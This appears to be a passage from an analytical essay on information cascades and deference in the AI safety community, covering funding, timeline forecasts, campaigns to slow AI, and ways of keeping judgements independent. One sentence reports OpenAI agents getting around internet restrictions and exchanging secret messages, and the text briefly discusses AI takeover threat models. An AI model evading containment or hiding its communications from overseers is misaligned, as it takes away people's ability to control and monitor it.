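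Those two opinions are compatible. In the binary model, a first mover who is only slightly more accurate than her colleagues is the best judge in the field, and the field still does worse by copying her. Whether Yudkowsky was the best judge therefore does not settle whether so many people were wise to follow him.

It is harder to judge whether the mistakes were visible at the time. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted, in 2006 or 2010, that a clear explanation of the danger would attract talented people who then tried to build the technology themselves. Another commenter thought a 2010 scandal on LessWrong should have served as a warning, because alarm about a supposedly dangerous idea had only made people fixate on it. That commenter admitted to not foreseeing the problem either. The early writings do seem to have had this effect. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer,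 traces Sam Altman's decision to found OpenAI to them. But if hardly anyone foresaw the bad consequences, few people had contrary evidence to ignore.

Dai's old posts show that at least one well-informed person publicly disagreed, whereas in a cascade people with contrary signals join anyway and keep quiet about them. Dai asked Benson-Tilsen why others had not noticed the same mistakes, and suggested that Yudkowsky might have been right given what people knew, that seeing the errors might have taken an unusual mind, or that his confidence and reputation might have kept readers from seeing them. Dai also wondered whether money had played a part, since an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded was paying some of them. Benson-Tilsen said he had felt that being paid obliged him *not* to defer. He thought the larger question of why others had missed the mistakes was a good one but outside the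 subject of his post, and it remains open.

Garfinkel suggested in 2018 that sceptics without expertise might stay silent for fear of sounding ignorant, and would not bother to become experts just to object. That would be closer to reputational herding than to a cascade, because the sceptics would still have doubts but not voice them.

Followers can also misjudge what their leaders believe. In 2020 Garfinkel agreed with a commenter that people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. Career choices reveal little about such views, since someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent may take the same job at the same institute as someone who puts it at 80 per cent. A newcomer who sees only that both have joined could easily suppose that both think a catastrophe is nearly certain.

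A cascade may also have settled on the right answer. Garfinkel felt that something had gone wrong with the community's reasoning but was less sure that it had put too much money or talent into AI, since hardly anyone was working on the problem in 2017. If people would have reached the same priorities after checking everything themselves, copying saved them time.

### Arguments, money and recruitment

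The simplest alternative is that people read the arguments and found them good. Much of the testimony fits this, including the credit that prominent researchers give to Yudkowsky's writings. Someone persuaded by an essay has been influenced by its author, but has not ignored her own judgement. But persuasion and deference feel much the same to the person experiencing them, as Clarke's reader observed.

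Another reason to join was that few people were working on the subject. This reason works against herding, because each new arrival weakens it for the next. It was strong in 2018, when Garfinkel counted fewer than a hundred people, but it is weaker now. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and by 2025 the programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

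Money cannot explain how the agenda began, because most of it arrived later. According to a commenter in Garfinkel's question session, Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, explained in September 2016 why he had come to take AI risk more seriously. Two years later, only about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants went to such risks. Money better explains why people stay. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million to work on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025, and a few like-minded donors pay for much of the training of new researchers. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) If a few early writings persuaded one major funder, they could have shaped the whole field through its grants, even if no researcher copied another.

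The fashion for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers, suggests how this can happen. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to grant-makers associated with them. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, explained more cheerfully why their colleagues had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These are all payoff externalities. The example also counts against the idea that Yudkowsky and Bostrom set the field's agenda permanently, since Hendrycks blames much more recent patrons.

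Selective recruitment can produce agreement without any copying. Suppose a thousand students read the classic argument, and the hundred who find it convincing take up the work. Everyone in the resulting field agrees, though each person judged the argument independently. If only two hundred students had read it and half had been convinced, the field would look the same from inside, even though the argument would have convinced half its readers instead of a tenth. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the readers who were not convinced. Garfinkel thought that many AI researchers, perhaps most, were unconvinced, at least by summaries of the argument. He also noted that AI is unusually fun to talk about, so people may have stayed in the field partly because they enjoyed the subject.

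Open Philanthropy surveyed some of those who did stay. In late 2020 Rose asked roughly 200 people, most of them working on or interested in the long-term future, what had most increased their positive impact on the world. The works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both among the seven strongest influences across several measures, along with career advisers, student groups and Peter Singer's books. But on the one measure that also included personal contacts, writings of all kinds received only about 15 per cent of the credit, compared with about 40 per cent for organisations and about 30 per cent for conversations with particular people.

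Before the survey, Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter more than a hundred times as much as the rest. The survey found that influence was spread much more evenly. This weakens the idea that a few texts decided everything, though perhaps by less than the percentages suggest. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which was one of the seven strongest influences, and a student group that discusses *Superintelligence* gets the credit when it passes on the book's agenda.

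The respondents were also a narrow group. They had first heard of these ideas at age 20 on average, and the groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for roughly half of the influence of all effective altruism groups, including those outside universities. Open Philanthropy had invited people it expected to do a lot of good, so the survey covers almost entirely success stories and contains very little information about people who heard the same arguments and left.

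Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the field passes on its ideas. Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) lists the four activities they examined: community-building through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each could spread deference. Newcomers to a forum see which ideas others praise, people can repeat a forecast without its reasoning, and the judges of a prize decide what counts as a good answer. But the same activities also spread arguments and attract critics. Ahmed and her colleagues describe a community whose practices reinforce one another, which would fit either a cascade or a sound, well-organised field.

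Transformer reports that working in AI alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, a selective site for technical discussion. Researchers must first earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. These habits make an outsider's objection less likely to reach the people who need to hear it. They also save time, which is a serious advantage when even the fastest conferences, as one research director complained, take about three months to publish a paper.

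### Camps that did not follow

A research community about the same size as AI safety has grown up with a different agenda, which suggests that a few early writings did not settle everything. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to work on fairness, accountability and the present harms of deployed systems. By their count, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 mixed the two.

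More than four in five collaborations were between authors in the same group, and 5 per cent of the papers supplied over 85 per cent of the connections between the groups. The early writings therefore set the agenda for one part of the study of AI's dangers and had almost no effect on another. Two separate cascades would produce this pattern, but so would two groups that cared about different things. The divide may also be less sharp than it seems, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists.

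AI safety also had camps. A commenter in Garfinkel's question session, who had entered the field in 2016, remembered that there was already a "MIRI view" and a rival programme from Christiano that year. Disagreements on several fundamental questions were so hard to resolve that people with different views sometimes stopped talking to each other. The commenter had shared an office for months with people whose views seemed badly mistaken, and had never discussed those views with them. People who had stopped using their own judgement would be unlikely to have disagreed for so long.

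Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to make a very capable AI safe, but they agreed that this was the problem to solve. Early writings could easily influence the choice of problem more than the choice of solution, because people busy testing solutions have little reason to ask whether another problem matters more. But the choice of problem is also where a good argument best explains the agreement, because people can reach that choice independently. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance would come nearer. Wiener could not have been following Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so his warning is a separate signal in favour of the concern. It does not support the choice of decision theory or the hope that a small team could solve the problem first.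 A cascade is most likely in those narrower choices, because the testimony of copying is most direct there and Dai objected to them at the time.

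## How AI strategy opinion has changed, compared with what the model predicts

Opinion in AI strategy has shifted several times since *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and how it shifted is a clue to why people agreed. Modest new public information can reverse a cascade. A well-founded consensus should move only in proportion to the evidence. If ten independent tests, each right 60 per cent of the time, all favour an idea that started at even odds, one further test against it lowers its probability only from 98.3 to 97.5 per cent, which gives nobody reason to change course. If people hold a view because of their careers or identity, even strong evidence should barely move them.

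This test is hard to apply because a sudden change of opinion points to a cascade only if the news behind it was small, and people disagree about how big a piece of news was. Beliefs can also change a lot without changing anyone's choices, since a person either works on AI risk or doesn't.

### The argument from a sudden jump

The early writings assumed that a single AI system would suddenly leap ahead of all others. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, explained how much depended on this assumption. Without such a leap, it is hard to see how one system could overpower the rest of the world. People could also learn to control AI by trial and error, because weaker systems would probably reveal bad goals before stronger ones could hide them.

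By 2019 several prominent arguments about AI risk no longer depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that AI systems with the wrong goals could spread through the economy gradually and still leave human values with little influence. Others worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the one based on a sudden jump, and that the risks unrelated to control of AI were rarely existential in scale. People who had already prioritized AI still did so.

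In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned about *justification drift*, in which people keep a priority while their reasons for it change. He compared it to a car's "check engine light" because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning but does not prove it. When an audience member asked whether he had seen any drift, he said he had, including in himself. He had first worried about catastrophic accidents and had come to put more weight on political instability. He had also met technical researchers who used to fear an explosive jump in AI's abilities and now defended the same concern without assuming such a jump. He thought his own change might have been sensible but was still something of a warning sign.

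One innocent explanation is that better arguments replaced worse ones. Another is that a person's case for her work can weaken a lot and still be strong enough. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, with 7 points from a sudden jump and 3 from everything else. If she then decides that a jump is half as likely as she thought, her total falls to 6.5 per cent. If 1 per cent would have been enough to justify her career, she stays in it. In a bad case of justification drift, she would raise her estimate of the other risks by just enough to keep the total at 10 per cent.

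Garfinkel's recollections in 2020 fit the innocent reading, because he thought overall concern had fallen. In his online question session, he said that over the previous three years people had become less confident in sudden progress and very short timelines, more interested in a range of other problems, and less gloomy. One reader of Adamczewski's piece added that many people had always put the chance of a jump below 50 per cent and prepared for it anyway, so a lower estimate did not have to change their plans.

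New evidence cannot easily explain why confidence in the jump fell when it did. Garfinkel pointed out that people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and in some cases had. He thought Christiano's February 2018 post had been especially influential, and saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. If one blog post without new data can change a community's mind, its earlier view was probably fragile. But an argument can be new to its readers even when the facts in it are old, and readers who change their minds by working through it are not deferring to its author.

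A colleague of Garfinkel's remembered the period differently, with people at key organisations already saying in the summer of 2017, months before Christiano's post, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". The colleague thought few individuals had changed their minds, and that the average opinion had moved because younger researchers with different views had joined. Rohin Shah, one of those younger researchers, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

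The most likely explanation is that belief in the jump depended partly on deference and gave way easily, while the priority given to AI safety survived because it had other support. The explanation for the loss of belief in the jump is little better than a guess. There is better evidence that the priority had other support, since newcomers who rejected the classic argument still chose to work on AI safety. Both claims rely on a few people's memories, because nobody recorded how worried people were before and after the change, or how much of the worry came from each argument.

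The reasons for concern about AI have continued to change. Some people who used to focus on human extinction now worry more that a small group will use AI to seize power. One of them listed good reasons for the shift, including faster progress than expected in getting AI systems to understand what people want, but also suspected that it came partly from deferring to the general mood.

### Slowing AI down

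Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that people worried about extinction were willing to avoid speeding up AI, but few considered actively slowing it down, an option she had seen "dismissed and ignored". She meant this broadly, from reducing funding for AI in general to halting particular kinds of work until researchers could be confident that they were safe. She thought people were applying a double standard, because they would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine but thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

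Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed that there had been relatively little work on slowing AI, but he thought many of Grace's arguments answered misconceptions about AI policy in general.

Some of the reasons people gave Grace for not trying to slow AI were strategic: a careful country would lose the race to a reckless one, global coordination was too hard, or a delay would gain only a few years. Others were social. People at AI companies were friends and useful allies of the safety community, so campaigning against their work felt like a betrayal. Supporters of technology did not want to sound like Luddites, and the idea of slowing AI made some people think of sabotage or terrorism. Grace agreed with another writer that the subject was under a "quasi-taboo".

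The cascade model does not explain a taboo well. In a cascade, people sincerely conclude that the crowd is probably right and have no reason to avoid discussing the question, whereas under a taboo they stay silent because speaking would damage their reputation or lose them allies. Grace did describe one habit closer to a cascade, answering "of course not" and then giving the matter no further thought.

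The public position changed quickly. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Grace's essay "seminal" and reports that support for slowing AI has become far more common in the community since then.

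By the autumn of 2026 the idea had reached national politics. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both the United States and Britain. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global AI slowdown (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*). Eleven days later American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But open advocacy has not yet produced much law. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that American legislation had largely stalled.

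Grace's essay appeared on 22 December 2022, 22 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects on opinion. The best evidence that her arguments had an effect of their own is that she had been making them in conversation for many months, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and thought that people were moving towards her view. A reader who had been hesitant about an early draft later remembered a large change in people's strategies at around the time of publication, but either the essay or ChatGPT could explain that change.

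One of the objections Grace had recorded was that nobody could persuade AI professors of the danger, let alone the public. The essay could not weaken that objection much, but once millions of people had used ChatGPT, the objection was much weaker and slowing AI became a more realistic goal. This change resembles the models in which the right choice may have changed.

Later events also gave politicians reasons that did not come from a debate among safety researchers. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) opens with an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. Amodei published his call for a slowdown days after an Anthropic employee resigned over the technology's safety.

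ChatGPT and the events that followed it almost certainly caused most of the change among politicians and the public. Within the safety community, the essay probably helped by making it respectable to discuss a subject that many people had avoided, though how much it contributed is very uncertain. A weakening taboo explains the speed of the change there better than a broken cascade does. A monthly count of forum posts from 2022 about slowing AI would help show what caused the change. If these posts became more common before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, ChatGPT could not have caused that early increase.

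Slowing AI has become a more popular idea, but that doesn't prove people have examined the case for it. A reader of Grace's draft complained that the arguments gaining the most support, such as lost jobs and copyright violations, would also count against many technologies that nobody should stop.

### AI timelines

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's report gave the field a detailed forecast to start from. It estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world, and when somebody could afford that much. The median date was around 2050. In October 2022, people who were asked whose timelines they followed still named Cotra most often, but she had already brought her own median forward to about 2040 that August, three months before ChatGPT was released.

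People can adjust a forecast date freely, so a cascade about dates can form only if they repeat an earlier date unchanged. Everyone can still anchor on a widely copied forecast and adjust it too little.

Most worries about copying had concerned short timelines. In an online exchange about Cotra's report, one participant objected when Daniel Kokotajlo called twenty years or more a "long" timeline, because presenting such a view as normal, without published arguments for it, could set off an information cascade. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario about very rapid progress, denied that he was presenting his view as the consensus. He agreed that information cascades were a big problem, but thought they were one of the main reasons the community's timelines were so *long*.

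He offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. He had asked readers of one of his posts for two dates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also took other people's opinions into account. The dates from their own reasoning were notably earlier. He also thought that people with timelines under fifteen years often kept quiet or were vague about their arguments because they feared the details would help someone build dangerous AI. Short timelines also carried more stigma because they sounded crazier to the wider public.

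The poll does show people overruling their independent impressions, as they would if they were deferring to others. If someone's own reasoning suggests fifteen years and she gives equal weight to experts who say thirty-five, she will answer twenty-five. But Kokotajlo's readers were probably more open to short timelines than most people, and moving part of the way towards expert opinion is not a cascade. The other evidence concerns what people say in public. Stigma is a motive for reputational herding, and if people with short timelines keep quiet, everyone else gets a biased sample, much as readers do when journals publish only positive results.

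Opinion may also have shifted earlier on little evidence. Garfinkel remembered very short timelines becoming less popular between about 2017 and 2020, and could think of little new evidence for the change except that powerful AI had not yet arrived. If he was right, opinion moved away from the view that later progress would support. But his colleague recalled no such general shift, and knew one influential researcher whose very short timelines had become even shorter.

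In surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, the forecast for human-level AI shifted by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. By the next survey in October 2023, fourteen months later, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been released and expected dates had moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. The 2,778 respondents had published at six leading conferences, so most were outside the small circle that read Cotra and Kokotajlo. Their forecasts moved in the same direction as the safety community's, most likely because both groups were responding to the same evidence.

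The size and timing of the shift still look odd. AI improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, so researchers who followed the evidence closely should probably have changed their forecasts more in those years and less in the following fourteen months. Perhaps many took the trend seriously only once they could use its results themselves. The measurements are also rough, since researchers gave very different answers to two questions about very similar achievements, one about machines that could do every task and one about the full automation of work. A shift of several decades in their answers may therefore reflect a smaller change in what they expected.

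In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared some shorter-term forecasts, including his own, with eighteen months of results. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
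| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23 per cent (Todd, well above the average) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes four times out of five, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
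| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. According to Todd, events moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

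These results support Kokotajlo's view that people underestimated how fast progress would be, but they support his explanation much less. The general public did not get its expectations from the safety community, yet it underestimated progress by even more. If anything, community members who adjusted their views towards outside opinion were pulled in the wrong direction by people who knew less.

Todd's errors, as he describes them, can be explained without herding, because many people looking at the same graphs could have made them independently. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On the kind of curve they follow, going from 10 to 20 per cent is as big a step as going from 2 to 4, but he had expected the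 equivalent step to be more like 10 to 12. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

We can be fairly confident that shared evidence best explains why timeline forecasts have moved so far since 2022. Deference to cautious forecasts may have delayed the change, as Kokotajlo suspected, but the evidence is thin. Also, most of the forecasts that Todd compared looked only a year or two ahead. The results make Cotra's median of 2050 look late but don't test it directly, because that was a forecast of when AI would transform the world.

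### Right about progress, right about strategy

The people who took AI seriously in 2014 were right about progress in AI that most experts missed. One journalist, who had criticised the effective altruism movement's interest in AI risk in 2015, conceded in 2026 that he had been badly wrong about the technology. A reader who had also been a sceptic accepted that the movement had been right about progress, but doubted that its work had made AI much safer, arguing that AI companies would have had commercial reasons to do much of the same research anyway.

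The two judgements can differ because a strategy depends on more than a forecast. Suppose it takes thirty years of technical research to make very capable AI safe. If such AI is forty years away, the research programme that the early writings recommended could finish in time. If it is ten years away, the programme will probably fail unless somebody also slows AI down, which Grace found almost nobody was discussing. Faster progress than expected would then vindicate the early warnings but count against the strategy that came with them.

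AI researchers' opinions on when advanced AI will arrive and on how much priority safety research should get have also moved separately. In the AI Impacts surveys, their expected dates came forward by decades between 2022 and 2023, but the share who wanted more priority for safety research stayed at about 70 per cent.

People who agree that AI is advancing fast still disagree about what to do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei had proposed a law to slow the most advanced development, while AI safety experts warned that the law would still allow dangerous progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safeguards were in place. Choosing between these proposals requires knowing whether governments can enforce a ban and what safety researchers would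 achieve with the extra time, neither of which can be learned from an accurate forecast of AI's abilities.

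## Ways to keep judgements independent

Cascades waste evidence because people see what others have chosen before they choose for themselves. Courts, clinics and journals have rules that interrupt this process, and some of these rules are far older than cascade theory. The rules often burden people who don't benefit from them.

### Who speaks first

In *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), Herbert Danby's translation of the rules of ancient Jewish courts, the eldest judge speaks first in ordinary cases. In capital cases, 23 judges sit and the junior ones speak first, so that they don't base their opinions on those of their elders. Later Jewish law added that juniors who heard the greatest judge first might feel unworthy to disagree. It also counted two judges as one if they gave the same reason, which kept a copied argument from counting twice.

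In the cascade model, letting the best-informed person decide last stops their choice from overriding everyone else's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues saw this advantage but could not easily think how such an order would arise by itself. Suppose a committee has two juniors whose evidence is right 60 per cent of the time and a chair whose evidence is right 65 per cent of the time. Anyone who is undecided goes by their own evidence. If the chair speaks first, the juniors agree with her whatever their own evidence suggests, and the committee is right 65 per cent of the time. If she speaks last, she hears two opinions that reflect the juniors' own evidence and gives way when both go against her, which makes her right 67 per cent of the time.

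Having junior members speak first helps only a little, and enlarging the committee does not add much, because the juniors soon start to follow one another. If 23 equally able judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and speak in turn, the last one is right about 69 per cent of the time. If they instead voted secretly and simultaneously, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time.

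Letting juniors speak first also does not stop them from guessing what their seniors expect to hear. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) studied committees whose members want to look well informed, and found that letting the least expert speak first is not always the best order. No speaking order reveals everything the members know, and a committee of more able experts can herd more and make worse decisions. Even when members vote honestly, the best order may not start with the least able. In one model of a three-person jury, the verdict is most reliable when the juror of middle ability votes first, then the most able, then the least able.

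### Keeping first opinions secret

Two doctors are choosing between two possible diagnoses, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If they agree without consulting each other, they are right 94 per cent of the time. If the second doctor just endorses the first one's diagnosis, they are right only 80 per cent of the time. The patient hears two matching opinions in both cases. For this reason, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested in 1992 that it may be better not to tell the second doctor what the first one thought.

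In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Elmore and colleagues tested the effect of telling dermatopathologists about an earlier diagnosis. According to The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, 149 specialists each diagnosed 18 skin biopsies, which ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. A year later they looked at the same slides again, and this time some were told an earlier diagnosis. A panel of three experts had also reviewed every slide.

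Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that dermatopathologists made more or less severe diagnoses to match earlier ones, and that the earlier diagnoses drew them away from correct answers. The effect was similar among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Most still preferred to see the earlier diagnosis.

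The trial is strong evidence that a first opinion changes the second, because it compared each specialist with their own earlier judgement. It is weaker evidence about how much hiding the first diagnosis would help in an ordinary clinic, where a correct first diagnosis can also save the second doctor from a mistake. The second doctor can keep much of that benefit by looking at the slide and the patient's history, writing down a diagnosis, and only then comparing it with the first.

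Independent opinions cannot make up for evidence that is missing from the microscope slide. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* found that errors on 240 difficult lesions were fewest when every lesion got a second opinion and all opinions came from specialists. But no strategy did much to settle disagreements over the earliest melanomas.

Journals and funders can apply the same rule by having reviewers submit their scores before seeing anyone else's and by not telling a referee that another journal has rejected the paper. The melanoma trial supports this only indirectly, since reading a slide is not much like judging a research proposal.

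Publishing a running total of reviewers' judgements can start a cascade even if their names are hidden. In the binary model, a newcomer needs to know only how far one choice leads the other, so a download count or a list of popular papers can have the same effect. The experiments with songs and with AI agents choosing papers suggest that hiding such counts spreads attention more widely. Hiding them also makes good work harder to find, so a reasonable compromise is to hide the counts at first and show them later.

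The 1992 paper considers a similar delay, in which nobody sees the first few choices until all of those have been made. It mentions Super Tuesday, when many southern American states hold their primaries on the same day, as an attempt to avoid the effects of voting in sequence. Suppose every test is right 60 per cent of the time and the first ten researchers choose without seeing one another's choices. On average they make 4 wrong choices, compared with about 3.8 if they choose in sequence. Everyone after them has better information, and the improvement in the next two researchers' choices is enough to make up the loss. In a field of a hundred people, hiding about the first thirty choices gives close to the best result, with 79 people choosing correctly on average instead of 63.

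### When everyone agrees

Outsiders often cannot check whether people judged independently. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses judges who may be under an influence that makes them unanimous whether or not the defendant is guilty.

Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and each of five judges is right 80 per cent of the time. If the judges are certain to vote independently, five votes for guilt make the odds of guilt 1,024 to 1, and a vote of four to one makes them 64 to 1. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has bribed or frightened all five into convicting, a unanimous verdict makes the odds only 32 to 1. The split verdict still makes them 64 to 1, because a lone dissenter shows that the judges were free to disagree. If the chance of such pressure is 10 per cent, a unanimous verdict makes the odds only about 4 to 1.

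A cascade is not quite so bad, because the first few choices depend on evidence, so the direction of the crowd gives some information about the truth. But in a field where dissent could end a career, a few well-informed dissenters make the majority's view more credible.

### Groups that work apart

Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest that society may do better with separate groups that combine only later. If a hundred people in a single group fall into a cascade, they have used only the evidence of the first few members. If they work in five separate groups of twenty, each group falls into its own cascade, based on the evidence of its own first few members, so someone who later compares the groups has five samples of evidence.

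The table shows how much this helps when every test is right 60 per cent of the time and anyone who compares groups accepts the conclusion most of them reached.

| Arrangement | Chance that people who choose later are right |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees all earlier choices | 63 per cent |
| Five groups work apart, then compare | 74 per cent |
| Nine groups work apart, then compare | 80 per cent |
| Nobody sees the first 10 choices until all are in | 76 per cent |
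| Nobody sees the first 30 choices until all are in | 87 per cent |
| 101 people publish their test results | 98 per cent |

Publishing the evidence works far better than the other methods, so separating people into groups makes most sense where they cannot easily share or check each other's evidence. Delay also works better than separation here, because each group of twenty still leaves most of its members' knowledge unused.

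How much separation helps depends on whether the groups have different evidence and eventually talk. Five groups that start from the same famous essay may all repeat its mistakes, and copies of one AI model can produce similar ideas without any contact. Early contact is also risky. In an example from the 1992 paper, France and Britain are in opposite cascades, and one person can see both countries and be seen by both. Her choice may break one of the cascades, which helps if that cascade was mistaken. If she chooses before either country has learned much, people lose one of their two samples of evidence.

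Groups that have spent years apart may also refuse to learn from each other, since by then each has its own jobs and journals. Setting a date in advance for them to compare their work would help, though I know of no field that has tested this.

### Saying whom one follows

Secrecy and separation only work if somebody can control what people see, and nobody can do that for opinions about AI timelines, which people pick up in conversation. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke asks people to say where their dates come from instead of just saying "median 2040". They might say that they defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, that they put their own numbers into her framework after half an hour's reflection, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust.

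Suppose five people tell a newcomer that they expect human-level AI in 2040, but four of them are copying the fifth. Her own estimate is 2060, and she thinks that anyone's independent estimate, including hers, is typically ten years off. If she treats the five reports as independent, she averages six estimates, gets 2043, and expects to be about four years off. But she has only two independent estimates, which average 2050, with a typical error of about seven years. The copying makes her answer seven years too early and makes her too confident in it.

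If the four copiers name their source, she can correct the mistake by removing the false evidence. They may also have independent impressions that the copying hid, say 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060. If they report those too, she has six real estimates, which average about 2052 and are typically only four years off.

A named source also makes a copied date easier to update. When Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, it was easy to correct anyone who had quoted "Cotra's 2050", but a "2050" quoted without her name could keep circulating.

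Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, recommends that people who adjust a probability towards other people's opinions share both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. Suppose someone's own model gives 25 per cent, the consensus is 90 per cent, and she gives them equal weight. If she reports only the result, 57.5 per cent, a listener who averages it with the consensus counts the consensus twice and gets about 74 per cent.

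Benson-Tilsen also tries to make honesty about deference less embarrassing. If people are expected to defend any view they state, someone who is deferring has to stay silent, do a lot of research or pretend. Benson-Tilsen suggests they name the person they trust and invite critics to debate that person instead. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as visible errors or a record of plausible arguments that turned out wrong.

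Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this improves a group's beliefs, and there are reasons to expect modest results. People may not know how much they defer, as was true of the melanoma specialists. One of Clarke's readers warned that independent impressions and overall views "bleed into each other over time". Another spent a year asking people to name whom they deferred to on timelines and often got no answer. Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus" when they asked experts what to work on.

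Disclosing sources can also make a leader more influential, because listeners learn whom to follow each time they hear a name. But it takes little effort, and even a rough answer to "where did you get that?" would have helped the newcomer with her five reports.

### Paying for unpopular work

A subsidy changes what researchers gain from their choices without changing the information they see. It can pay for checks that are not worth their cost to any one researcher. If a thorough test raises one person's chance of being right from 63 to 90 per cent, a hundred others who rely on the published result will make about 27 more correct choices between them. It is therefore worthwhile for a funder to pay for a test that costs as much as ten correct choices are worth, even though any individual who paid for it would lose money.

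The risky jumps in Weisberg's simulations represent a different subsidy, similar to a programme at the US National Science Foundation. The jumps brought small but significant gains, which are not enough reason to expect such grants to transform a real field.

Most risky projects fail, and a funder may struggle to tell which neglected ideas are good. Researchers may also relabel ordinary projects as risky. Paying people simply for disagreeing would be worse, since others learn nothing from such dissent. A funder avoids some of these problems by paying for a test of a popular idea and requiring publication whatever the result.

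### The case for deference

The strongest objection to keeping judgements independent is that deferring to others is often the most accurate option. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, sets out this argument before rejecting part of it. Nobody has time to investigate every important question, experts know things that outsiders do not, and combined forecasts have a record of beating individuals who think they can do better. People who know little about a subject are also poorly placed to judge their own reasoning about it. The writer had half-jokingly considered choosing a forecaster by rolling a die and planning a career around that person's forecast.

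An amateur who cares only about her own accuracy has a strong reason to defer to an expert. Suppose an expert's date is typically ten years off and an amateur's is twenty years off. An amateur who adopts the expert's date halves her error. The best weighted average of the two dates, with four fifths of the weight on the expert's, reduces it only slightly further, to about nine years.

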